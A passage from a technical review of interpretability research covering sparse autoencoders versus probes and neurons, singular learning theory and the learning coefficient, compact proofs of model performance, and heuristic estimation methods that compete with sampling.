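*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) partially defends SAEs. Across seeds, models and SAE designs, the features that recurred carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Those that did not recur each had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Together, though, these unstable features occupied much the same low-dimensional regions of the activations in every run.

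Two runs can find the same plane and still share no features. Suppose one run describes the plane with two perpendicular directions, and the other uses the same pair rotated by 45° within the plane. Every cosine similarity between the two pairs is about 0.71 in absolute value, so no directions match if the threshold is 0.8. A researcher could then reasonably trust a claim about the plane, but not a description attached to one of the directions.

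### Plain probes on unfamiliar data

SAEs might still be useful if their entries helped people detect something that simpler tools miss. To test this, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained classifiers to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on kinds of jailbreaks that were not in the training data (*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, 2025).

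Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect and took little compute, while probes built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse. The team had expected the SAE probes to have an advantage, because an ordinary probe can draw on every activation in a layer and so may pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts. A probe restricted to a few interpretable SAE features should have less opportunity to do so. The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and parallel work.

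Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of probing tasks. SAE probes sometimes outperformed standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to the set of methods a researcher could combine or choose between did not consistently improve results. Simple baselines also did about as well as SAEs at finding misleading correlations and mislabelled or otherwise poor data, where SAEs had at first looked promising.

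These comparisons favour probes in one respect, since a researcher with labelled examples of harmful intent already knows what to look for. Researchers cannot train a probe for a concept they have not thought of, but an SAE's dictionary might reveal one. The results therefore count against SAEs as classifiers more than as tools for discovery. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the researchers behind the wider comparison, adds that some future form of SAE might be useful and that people with a promising idea should pursue it, but distinguishes this from believing that current SAEs are good.

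Joshi and colleagues defend SAEs differently. They argue that SAE probes fail on unfamiliar data because the training data did not determine which features should generalise. If they are right, that is a reason to add constraints or more varied data rather than abandon SAEs. The explanation is plausible, but it does not account for why ordinary probes, trained on the same prompts, generalised so well.

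### The case for single neurons

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular largely because individual neurons, the hidden units in a transformer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, seemed impossible to interpret. Many responded to apparently unrelated things. In 2023, OpenAI researchers classed about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by their most generous measure. That year, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0.

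The case for neurons had begun to recover by January 2026, when Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons describe a model as sparsely as SAEs do. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had started the OpenAI project, made a much stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood.

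Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image network behind many of the classic examples, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% were. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons did not make this network hard to interpret, but it is less direct evidence about language models, which have to represent far more.

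Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain the mixed neurons that remain. In this account, a neuron develops new functions from old ones during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call these unrelated. If Cammarata is right, a neuron's functions can be traced back through training, whereas under the usual account of superposition a network combines features simply because they rarely interfere.

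Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is rough. It depends on how weak an activation has to be before a researcher ignores it, and on what counts as a single concept. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In smaller samples restricted to strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

### Removing the weak activations

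*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small blocks of neurons, called experts. When they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

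Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these connections into "modes", each with its own computational function. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but they say that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

AI agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

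- A judge model used the description to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Switching a neuron off harms the model's predictions. Substituting activations guessed from the description repaired 73% of the repairable harm, in the range where the neuron is strongly active.
- Text written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

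The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because random text is an easy comparison. A neuron for Colorado would pass most of the time with the overly broad description "US states". Also, suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it does and when it doesn't. In ordinary text, the neuron will fire strongly in only about 2% of the passages the judge flags. Repairing 73% of the harm is stronger evidence, since it tests what the neuron does in the model.

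### What a neuron writes

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines neurons through their outputs. Each MLP neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap translated these contributions into words with the J-lens, a tool that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

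In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what makes this neuron fire does not mention John.

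In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search at detecting harmful text, but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. They did about as well as trained methods at steering, where a researcher adds a neuron's output to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour.

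### Replies to the case for neurons

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each one, inneratom-ai found how many neurons the model had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that they use all their neurons on every token:

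| Dense family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose twentyfold. Both sides can cite these results as support. The share is the natural measure of how selectively a model uses its neurons, while the number better reflects the work of explaining everything the model does on one token. Explaining a single behaviour may require far fewer neurons.

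Part of the rise may come from the choice of limit. If a small model has a loss of 3 nats and a large one has a loss of 2, a 2.9% limit allows the small model an extra 0.087 nats but the large one only 0.058. The large model will need more neurons to meet this stricter limit.

inneratom-ai also found that Tigges and colleagues had left out a shared expert, which is active on every token. Counting it, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. If all the neurons compete in one ranking, it needs about 12%, which is still fairly sparse.

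Another objection is that expert neurons look selective partly because the router sends them only certain tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not tested this on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the objection may not apply there.

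A second reply concerns the texts used in the tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for behaviour nobody expected, and asks for the same tests on jailbreaks, system prompts, nonsense and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description that works on ordinary web text might fail on all of these. SAE probes did badly on this kind of test, and nobody has yet fully tested neurons this way.

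In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests that SAE researchers and neuron researchers could both be partly right. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, clean neurons would not make SAEs redundant, since many SAEs, including those of Heap and colleagues, are trained on the residual stream.

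Even interpretable neurons may have to be interpreted again for each new model. *Universal neurons in GPT2 language models* (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs across models. These neurons usually had clear interpretations. Studying neurons instead of SAE features avoids dependence on the SAE's seed, but the results still depend on the seed used to train the network.

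### Four meanings of a clean neuron

The measurements in these studies conflict less than the titles suggest, because each study measures something different. For example, someone who groups the texts that activate the "John" neuron will find password cracking and the Bible, and may count two functions. Shone and Dunlap look at its output and count one. Tigges and colleagues group its connections, so their count depends on whether two sets of inputs with the same effect belong to one mode. inneratom-ai counts it as one neuron whenever the model depends on it, regardless of what it represents.

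As with features, no experiment can settle which count is correct until researchers agree on what they are counting. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure, but a different result would refute Cammarata's figure only if the study used the same cut-off for weak activations and the same rule for merging related topics.

The best definition may depend on the use. An alarm that sounds whenever a neuron fires works well only if everything that activates the neuron is relevant, so the John neuron would be a poor detector of hacking. Steering depends on the neuron's output, so the same neuron would be suitable for that. Shone and Dunlap's practical results fit this distinction, though trained classifiers also had the advantage of labelled examples.

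### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues propose a more general way to sort out such disputes. They take three levels of causal claim from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and argue that evidence at one level does not support claims at the next. Applied to a model that sometimes refuses requests, the levels are:

| Evidence | Question | What it supports | What it does not support |
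|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do these activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism for refusal, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | Would this change have made the model refuse this prompt? | It would have, on this run | It would on other prompts |

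Observational studies compare p(y | h), the probability of refusal y given activations h, with the overall probability p(y). Intervention studies estimate p(y | do(h = h′)), where "do" means that the researcher sets the activations to h′.

Interventions with the same average effect can change individual cases differently. Suppose an intervention raises refusals from 40 to 60 out of 100 prompts. It might have turned 20 compliant answers into refusals and changed nothing else, or it might have turned 50 compliant answers into refusals and 30 refusals into compliant answers. In the second case, the intervention made the model comply with 30 requests it would otherwise have refused.

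Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a fully specified change to the activations, because a researcher can make the change, rerun the same prompt with the same random choices, and see what happens. Claims about a concept, such as what the model would have done had it thought the user was honest, are harder to test because the researcher has to know which activations represent that concept and what else to hold fixed.

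Evidence at the right level can also fit several explanations, as when two circuits can each do the same job. How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only require finding the right subspace, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires finding the individual elements within it. If so, the subspaces that recur across SAE seeds could be adequate for steering, even though their individual entries are not for editing.

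Tigges and colleagues present evidence from two of the levels. The 95% accuracy is an observation, and it supports the claim that the descriptions predict when neurons fire on text similar to the test text. It does not support the claim that the model uses the neurons for what the descriptions say.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. This intervention shows that together they add little to average performance on the texts used, but they may still matter for some tokens. If the original loss was 2 nats per token, the rise is 0.058 nats per token. If all of it fell on 1% of tokens, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8 nats and the probability of the right token would fall about 330-fold.

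The repair test also intervenes, but on individual neurons, and it comes closest to supporting the descriptions themselves. It would not show that a model wrote "Denver" on a particular occasion because its Colorado neuron fired. To test that, a researcher would have to rerun the prompt with the neuron switched off, and even then the answer might stay the same only because other neurons supplied the same information.

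Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons are meaningful units that researchers can use, and their interventions support this for the model and texts they studied. The stronger claim that neurons are the network's own building blocks would also require evidence against alternatives, such as SAE entries or groups of neurons that pass the same tests.

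## Theories that link a network's internal structure to its generalisation

Switching neurons off shows how much a network depends on them for the texts tested, but does not estimate the network's error on other texts. Several research programmes try to estimate expected error from internal structure. One uses the geometry of the parameters, and others use an account of what the network computes.

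### Many parameter settings, one function

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, starts from the fact that many settings of a network's parameters give the same function. Swapping two hidden units along with all their weights leaves the output unchanged, and so does changing a unit's incoming weights when its outgoing weight is zero. Statisticians call such models singular. In a regular model, each function has only one parameter setting, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction around the best one.

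The smallest useful example is a model that predicts w₁w₂x from one input x, when the true output is zero plus noise. Its excess squared error is proportional to w₁²w₂², which is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the optimal weights form two crossing lines. A regular model with two uncorrelated inputs predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its excess error is proportional to w₁² + w₂², so the loss is a bowl with a single minimum where both weights are zero.

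### What the learning coefficient measures

Both models have two parameters, but the cross has far more settings that are nearly perfect. If each weight lies between −1 and 1, these are the shares of all settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum:

| Tolerance ε | Bowl, w₁² + w₂² | Cross, w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

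Making the tolerance 100 times smaller shrinks the bowl's share 100-fold. It shrinks the cross's share only six- or sevenfold here, and by a factor that approaches 10 as ε gets smaller. The learning coefficient λ is the exponent in this relationship. For small ε, the volume of nearly perfect settings is approximately

V(ε) = c·ε^λ·(ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that matters less than λ. The bowl has λ = 1 and m = 1, while the cross has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A regular model with d parameters always has λ = d/2, but a singular one can have a much lower value.

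In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) defined λ separately for each minimum of the loss, so that trained networks can be compared. They interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when the tolerance is halved, which is one bit for the bowl and half a bit for the cross.

*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) gives two rules for calculating simple cases. If two losses have separate parameters, the coefficient of their sum is the sum of their coefficients, and the coefficient of their product is the smaller of the two. The loss w² has λ = 1/2, so the bowl has λ = 1 and the cross has λ = 1/2. Since w⁴ has λ = 1/4, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4 at the point where both weights are zero.

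λ also avoids the problem with sharpness described earlier. In the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)², settings that compute the same function can differ greatly in sharpness, but λ is 1/2 at all of them. Lau and colleagues proved that no smooth, invertible change of parameters can alter it.

### The free energy approximation

Bayesian learning does not choose a single parameter setting. It gives every setting a weight, which is its prior weight multiplied by e^(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L is the setting's average loss on them. It then predicts with the weighted average of all the settings. The approximate total weight of a region around a minimum follows in three steps:

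1. If a setting's loss is ε above the minimum, its weight is smaller by a factor of e^(−nε). Settings within about 1/n of the minimum therefore keep most of their weight, and those much further above it keep almost none.
2. The region's total weight is roughly e^(−nL)·V(1/n), where L is now the loss at the minimum. Since V(1/n) is roughly proportional to n^(−λ), this is e^(−nL)·n^(−λ).
3. Taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy, F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

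Bayesian inference gives more weight to regions with lower free energy. The first term of the free energy is lower when the fit is better, and the second is higher when complexity, measured by λ, is greater. Among solutions with equal loss, Bayesian inference therefore gives the most weight to the one with the lowest λ. *Patterning* (2026) calls this internal model selection.

The free energy of the whole model is also the total loss from predicting the examples one at a time and updating after each. The expected loss on the next example is therefore the expected difference between F at n + 1 and F at n. Because ln(n + 1) − ln n is about 1/n, this difference is approximately

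L + λ/n

where L is now the lowest population loss that the model can reach. With n = 1,000, the expected Bayesian generalisation error (the excess over L) is about 0.0005 nats for the cross and 0.001 for the bowl. The formula leaves out a smaller term for the multiplicity, which would lower the cross's error somewhat further.

The difference could be much larger for a network. With a million parameters and 50,000 examples, a λ of d/2 would give an excess loss of 10 nats, while a λ of 500 would give 0.01. Singular learning theory can therefore explain why counting parameters is misleading, if λ is small for real networks.

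The free energy also implies that the posterior can shift suddenly from one solution to another as the number of examples, n, grows. Suppose one solution has λ = 10, and a second has λ = 20 but a loss lower by 0.01 nats. The second has the lower free energy once 0.01n exceeds 10 ln n, at about 9,100 examples. At 5,000 examples, the first solution's free energy is lower by 35 nats, so it has e³⁵ times as much posterior weight. At 15,000 examples, the second solution's is lower by 54 nats, so almost all the weight has moved to it. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the theory to grokking.

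These formulas hold for large n and require the loss to be an analytic function of the parameters, which excludes ReLU units because they have kinks. The versions given here also require the noise in the loss to satisfy a condition, which holds if the model can represent the true distribution exactly.

### Estimating λ

Mathematicians have calculated λ exactly for some families of models, including deep linear networks, but not for language models. Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

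1. Start from the trained parameters w*.
2. Take many gradient steps on small batches of data, adding random noise to each and pulling the parameters back towards w*.
3. Average the loss over the settings visited and subtract the loss at w*.
4. Multiply the result by n/ln n.

For the bowl with n = 1,000, the average loss in step 3 is about 0.0069 above the minimum, if the pull towards w* is weak. Multiplying by 1,000/ln 1,000, or about 145, gives λ = 1. A more degenerate loss, where the parameters can change in more ways without raising the loss, gives a lower average loss and a lower estimate of λ.

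Lau and colleagues compared the estimates with the exact values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters and found them accurate. *From Global to Local* (2025) has since made such networks a benchmark for sampling methods. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that the sampling is still not guaranteed to converge. Tuning it can also take a lot of work when the correct value is unknown. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a related measure of local volume that needs fewer samples.

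When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated λ and raised test accuracy, even though most runs reached almost zero training loss. This fits the theory, but each training choice could affect λ and accuracy separately, which is also a weakness of the evidence about flatness.

### Stages in the training of a small language model

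Developmental interpretability studies how a network's internal structure forms during training, often by tracking λ. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLP layers. They divided training at the points where the λ curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage:

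| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned to predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | It began to use the positions of tokens and learned common sequences of three or four |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token developed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads developed, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it |
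| After 17,000 | They found no significant change |

The heads that later formed the induction circuit were already working together in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's output had measurably changed. Other training runs went through similar stages.

This method does not require knowing the mechanism in advance, unlike the progress measures that Nanda and colleagues derived from a trained modular-addition network. But a levelling-off in λ shows only that something may have changed, and researchers still have to find out what. With enough measurements, they could probably find some change in almost any interval of early training, so the match between stages and mechanisms is less impressive than if they had predicted the mechanisms. Hoogland and colleagues present their two models as case studies and do not claim to have shown that changes in λ cause changes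 in structure.

The estimated λ also fell during the third stage, whereas theories of training mostly describe growing complexity. A fall in λ at constant loss would lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full account of these stages an open problem.

Their second model learned linear regression from examples in its input. Over two late stages, its estimated λ fell markedly, and its predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. λ describes complexity relative to one data distribution, so a lower value does not guarantee that a network will cope with distribution shift.

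### A test against a known circuit

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) asked whether the geometry agrees with evidence from interventions. They studied how Pythia-1B, an open billion-parameter model, closes nested brackets. They identified a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 components (attention heads and MLP layers) using interventions alone. They then measured the geometry around every component's weights at 154 points in training.

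The standard sampling method moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When the pull back toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate depended only on that pull. Some earlier λ estimates for large models may therefore describe parameter settings whose predictions differ from the trained model's.

Ji and colleagues instead kept their samples within a region where the predictions hardly changed. The loss there was almost exactly quadratic. At the setting where they checked it, the correction for fourth-order terms was typically 0.032% of the estimate, so ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the estimate. Singular learning theory is meant to capture what curvature misses, which was very little at this scale.

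Changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in how much removing it affected the predictions. But the correlation was almost the same, 0.50, when each component's curvature was compared with the median effect across the whole model. Total curvature is therefore a better indicator of when the model is changing than of which component is responsible. At the end of training, a λ estimate ranked the components much as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text. The study covers one model and one artificial task, so other circuits might give a clearer match.

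### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The usual objection to singular learning theory is that its theorems describe Bayesian learning, while people train networks by gradient descent. Advocates of the theory acknowledge this difference, and *You Are What You Eat* (2025) states that gradient descent does not necessarily find the parameters that are most probable under Bayesian inference.

The formula λ/n applies to Bayesian averaging over settings, but a trained network is a single setting, so λ/n would not predict its test loss even if training found the best fit. Watanabe shows that in singular models, choosing the best-fitting setting gives a lower training loss than Bayesian averaging but a higher population loss. The many equivalent settings help a learner that averages over them, but they give a learner that picks a single setting more ways to fit noise.

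Gradient descent without noise can also get stuck near the first minimum it reaches, whereas a Bayesian sampler with any noise eventually explores every region in proportion to its weight. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) expresses this as a question of the order of limits. The result may depend on whether the noise goes to zero before or after the training time goes to infinity.

One reply is that noisy gradient descent is itself biased toward singular solutions. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction, in the limit of small steps. For example, the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero on the lines w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0. On the first line, λ is 1/2 except where the lines cross, and on the second it is 1/4. Larsson calculates that a process starting on the first line wanders along it until it reaches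 the second, where λ is lower, and then stays on the second line.

This happens because noise keeps pushing the parameters slightly off the first line. The loss rises less steeply away from the line near the crossing, so on average the gradient pushes the parameters towards the crossing. With w₁²w₂², they end up at the centre of the cross, where λ is the same as elsewhere on the cross but the multiplicity is higher.

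Larsson derived the likely limiting motion for a general analytic loss but did not prove that the process converges to it. The noise in ordinary training also varies by direction, because it depends on the data and the current parameters. The result concerns the training loss on a fixed dataset rather than the population loss that Watanabe's λ describes.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, come to a similar conclusion by modelling the late stages of training as diffusion through a porous material. They find that, under reasonable training settings, gradient descent settles locally into a Bayesian distribution modified to account for which regions gradient descent can reach. Hoogland and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues, who found that Bayesian inference and gradient descent both switched suddenly between solutions in small autoencoders. For larger models trained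 by gradient descent, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still calls the connection conjectural.

These results make it plausible that gradient descent favours low λ, but they do not show that λ/n predicts the generalisation error of trained networks. Researchers can measure λ only after training, as with the compressed file sizes in earlier bounds. λ and compressed size are related because the free energy is roughly the length of a message that uses nL nats to encode the data and λ ln n nats to encode the parameters. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) examines this link in transformers.

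### Turning an explanation into a proof

Singular learning theory measures how complex a solution is but does not identify what the solution computes. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of one trained network to prove a lower bound on that network's accuracy. Unlike the bounds discussed earlier, which hold for a whole class of models and depend on a random training sample, this bound applies to fixed weights and a fully specified set of inputs, so it holds regardless of how the network was trained.

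Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers from different random seeds to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no MLP layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers worked out the mechanism in one network and confirmed it in the others. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to.

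They then wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. Each strategy consists of a calculation on the network's weights and a proof that the result never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A mistaken explanation can therefore produce a weak bound but not a false one. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation:

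| Proof strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path from input to output separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the fact that attention increases with the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick that combines error terms more carefully | 2 million | 34.9% |
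| A crude approximation of the direct path | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second strategy avoids running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. It proves that if the network answers correctly on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also answer correctly on the rest. The third saves more work by grouping all the numbers well below the maximum and assuming the worst case for them, which makes the proof shorter but the bound looser.

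Several proof strategies replace the table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern, in which attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be higher, and so tighter, for networks that this simplified explanation described more accurately. The clearest of these trends explained about 41% of the variation between networks. A proof can therefore be used to test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that this test works for explanations obtained by any method.

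Like the bounds discussed earlier, these proofs are a less practical way to certify accuracy than testing the network on a random sample of inputs. Unlike a sample, they offer certainty, but the short ones guarantee a much lower accuracy than the network achieves. The proofs also need a precise description of the inputs, which exists for lists of numbers but not for English prose.

### Errors with no structure to exploit

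Gross and colleagues identify compounding structureless errors as the main obstacle to shorter proofs. Any simple explanation leaves out small details of the weights, and a proof has to allow for their worst possible combined effect.

Suppose an explanation leaves out 1,000 small terms, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, their sum is typically around 0.3 in magnitude. But a proof has to allow for a magnitude of 10 unless it can rule out that all the terms have the same sign. Checking every sign would make the proof long again.

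Gross and colleagues tried to prove a bound on the accuracy of a network with only one attention head, using a simple approximation for each of the three matrices that go into its attention scores. The individual errors were small, but when the proof assumed that they combined in the worst possible way, its limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the real error, and the bound on accuracy became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, understanding the mechanism better would not be enough to make proofs practical for large networks.

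### Estimates that can be revised

In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose using heuristic arguments to estimate quantities without requiring certainty. The initial estimate is based on the assumption that things are unrelated, and it changes when someone points out a connection.

Suppose a network makes a mistake only when two hidden units are active together, and each is active on 10% of inputs. These facts alone prove only that the error rate is at most 10%. Presuming that the units are independent gives an estimate of 1%. If a researcher then finds that the second unit is active on 80% of the inputs that activate the first, the estimate rises to 8%. In the example of 1,000 small terms, presuming independence gives the realistic figure of 0.3 instead of 10.

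A heuristic estimate can be badly wrong if nobody has noticed an important connection. Someone could also bias it in a chosen direction by pointing out only some of the connections. Heuristic estimates are therefore useful only if experience or theory shows that they are usually good.

The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit organisation where this work began, now judges its methods by whether they can beat random sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for fully connected networks with random weights. Given the weights of a particular network, their algorithm estimates its average output over random inputs without running it on any of them:

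1. It starts with the distribution of the inputs, which are independent Gaussian numbers.
2. At each weight matrix, it calculates how the means, covariances and higher-order statistics (called cumulants) change.
3. At each nonlinear operation, it approximates the new statistics from the old ones and ignores terms that are usually small in a wide network.
4. After the last layer, it reports the estimated mean.

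For a single ReLU unit whose input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Estimating this by sampling, with a standard error of 0.005, would take roughly 14,000 inputs. Deep networks have no such exact formula, so the algorithm has to approximate. Tracking more statistics makes it slower but more accurate.

For networks of width n and fixed depth, Wu and colleagues proved that the fastest version of the algorithm reaches a typical error of ε in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The theorem requires polynomial activation functions and ε no larger than about 1/n. The algorithm also did better than sampling in experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and four hidden layers, across computing budgets that spanned seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases it was more than 100 times better.

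The advantage over sampling was largest for rare events. A behaviour that occurs on one input in a billion will probably not appear in a sample of a million, but its probability can still be estimated from the distribution of activations. Such estimates would be valuable for a model that is safe on almost every input.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* traces its core method to an appendix of the 2022 paper. The team credits the goal of beating sampling with leading them to the details that made the method accurate. That goal also makes success easy to judge, since anyone can compare the method with sampling using the same amount of compute.

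Trained networks are a much harder case. In a wide network with random weights, most connections between activations are weak, so treating the activations as independent is nearly right. Training creates strong connections, which are what the network has learned. An algorithm would need an explanation of these connections before it could estimate anything accurately. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one network to imitate another, but the network it imitated had random weights.

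The Alignment Research Center's broader conjecture is the matching sampling principle. As Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presents it, an algorithm that uses a network's structure should be able to estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well. Unlike most interpretability research, the Center's *Competing with sampling* seeks explanations that another algorithm can use, whether or not a person can understand them.

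If the conjecture held for trained networks, it would directly connect interpretability to generalisation. An explanation would count as good if it accurately estimated population risk, and researchers could recalculate the estimate for a different distribution of inputs. But like compact proofs, the approach requires a formal description of the inputs. Wu and colleagues suggest board games, formal mathematics and simulated environments as suitable cases.

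### Scale-aware interpretability

Anyone constructing a compact proof or heuristic argument about a network has to decide which of its details are safe to ignore. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose adapting renormalisation, which physicists use to solve a similar problem.

A magnet contains many atoms that each point up or down. A physicist can replace every small block of atoms with one average value, work out how strongly neighbouring blocks affect each other, and repeat the process with larger blocks. An interaction that halves in strength at each step is about a thousand times weaker after ten steps, so it hardly affects the magnet as a whole. Physicists call interactions that weaken in this way irrelevant and those that grow stronger relevant.

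Greenspan and colleagues want to find the scales at which neural networks naturally organise information, measure which features matter at each scale, and obtain guarantees, or at least warning signs, about when fine details can be ignored. The last would address the obstacle in compact proofs if it showed that small errors die out instead of building up.

The evidence for these theories so far consists mainly of suggestive parallels. Diffusion image generators learn to remove noise in stages and settle the overall composition before the fine textures. Larger sparse autoencoders often split a general feature, such as one for scientists, into more specific ones, such as those for Einstein and Turing. Both facts fit the idea that networks represent information at several scales, but they don't show that what happens at one scale has little effect on another.

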